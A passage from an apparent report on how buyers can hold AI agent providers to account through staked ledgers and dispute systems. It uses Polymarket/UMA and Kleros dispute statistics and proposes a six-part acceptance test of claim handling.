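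With a $1,000 payout, r has to exceed 28% if a claim costs $278, but only 0.006% if it costs 6 cents. Fixed costs matter more. If auditing the contracts and looking after the keys cost $20,000 a year more than using an escrow platform, 100 valid claims a year would each cost an extra $200, and the platform would have to withhold more than one payout in five for the ledger to be worth using. With 10,000 claims, the extra cost would be $2 each, and the platform would have to withhold more than one payout in 500.

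A ledger is most useful when the parties have no platform they both trust, when the platform also runs the agent, or when suing in another country would be hopeless. A company that buys paper through an established marketplace would probably do better with ordinary escrow. Even with a ledger, it would still depend on the recording software and, in Hua and colleagues' system, on a trusted adjudicator.

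### Disputes in live use

Agents have begun to do paid work through marketplaces that hold payment in escrow. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched one in beta on June 30, 2026, with escrow for complex jobs (The Block, *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid*, 2026). No such marketplace appears to have published how many disputes its customers filed, won or abandoned.

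The best available record comes from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. It settles bets through UMA, the system Recourse sends its automatic claims to.

In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) reconstructed this history from the ledger up to November 30, 2025. He counted 159,447 proposed outcomes and 1,604 disputes, a rate of 1%. Of those disputes, 253 were over answers proposed after the question had already been reset once. The median time from these disputes to settlement was 2.8 to 3.7 days, depending on the version of Polymarket's contracts.

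Other counts also found low dispute rates, although they use different units. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found that 558 of 140,582 events (0.4%) were disputed, and that the disputed events had about $972 million in trading combined. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, under 1% of those settled through UMA. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of proposals were disputed.

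A low dispute rate can mean that few proposals are wrong or that few people check them. On the newest contracts in Nechepurenko's data, the first proposal matched the final result more than 99.7% of the time from September to November 2025. This match rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because an undisputed proposal automatically becomes the final result.

Polymarket has active watchers. In November 2025, 39 addresses filed 64 disputes on those contracts, though one person can control several addresses. Polymarket's questions are public and traders on both sides stand to lose money, whereas an agent's private session may have only one potential watcher. The 1% rate is therefore a poor guide to how many claims an agent provider should expect.

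Polymarket's disputes also show how a token vote can go wrong. *Accord* reports that in March 2025 one actor with about 25% of UMA's voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market. The Defiant (2026) summarises a May 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) also reports that voters held positions in markets they ruled on.

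The number of disputes is growing too. The Defiant reports more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

Wen and colleagues had five language models decide 259 resolved disputes using only information from before the vote. The best model agreed with UMA in 89.6% of them. The agreement rate doesn't show who was right in the other 27 cases, and a model that matched every vote, including any biased ones, would score 100%.

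Kleros has a smaller caseload. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) reports more than 1,500 disputes for Kleros since 2019 and fewer than 50 for Aragon Court, a similar service. Kleros (2025) reports that the beta of its second version reached 100 cases in September 2025. These totals don't show how many claimants won or gave up, which a provider would need to know to set its reserve.

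### An acceptance test

A buyer can test a finished system in six ways before relying on it. Someone independent of the provider should run the tests, with payouts large enough that losing one matters.

| Test | What the tester does | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Absent watcher | Keeps all voluntary watchers away, lets some $800 violations happen and files an inflated claim | Scheduled checks find at least the share of violations assumed when setting the slash, and nobody pays the inflated claim unexamined |
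| Withheld log | Makes the forbidden payment, deletes its record and ignores the adjudicator's request for evidence | The buyer still wins and gets paid |
| Replayed signature | Uses an old approval for a second payment, then attaches a checkpoint from another session to a claim | The system rejects both |
| Burst of claims | Gives 16 sessions the same faulty merchant list and files 16 valid claims within an hour | Every claimant gets the full payout |
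| Last-minute filing | Files a valid claim just before the deadline while the ledger is congested, then has the adjudicator stall | The claim counts, and the delay doesn't cost the buyer the right to a decision |
| Provider exit | Retires the rule and asks for the stake back the day after a violation | The buyer keeps the full filing period, and the money stays locked until every possible claim has ended |

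Neither system would pass all six tests as published. Recourse pays claims that nobody disputes, and its usual reserve of ten payouts can't cover 16 full claims. Hua and colleagues' system would fail the exit test because retiring the rule can shorten the filing period. It also has no scheduled checks to replace an absent watcher.

The tester should also run clean sessions, including one in which the provider's computer crashes and one in which the buyer approves a new merchant in the chat. Otherwise, a system with enough money could pass the log, burst, filing and exit tests by paying everyone who files.
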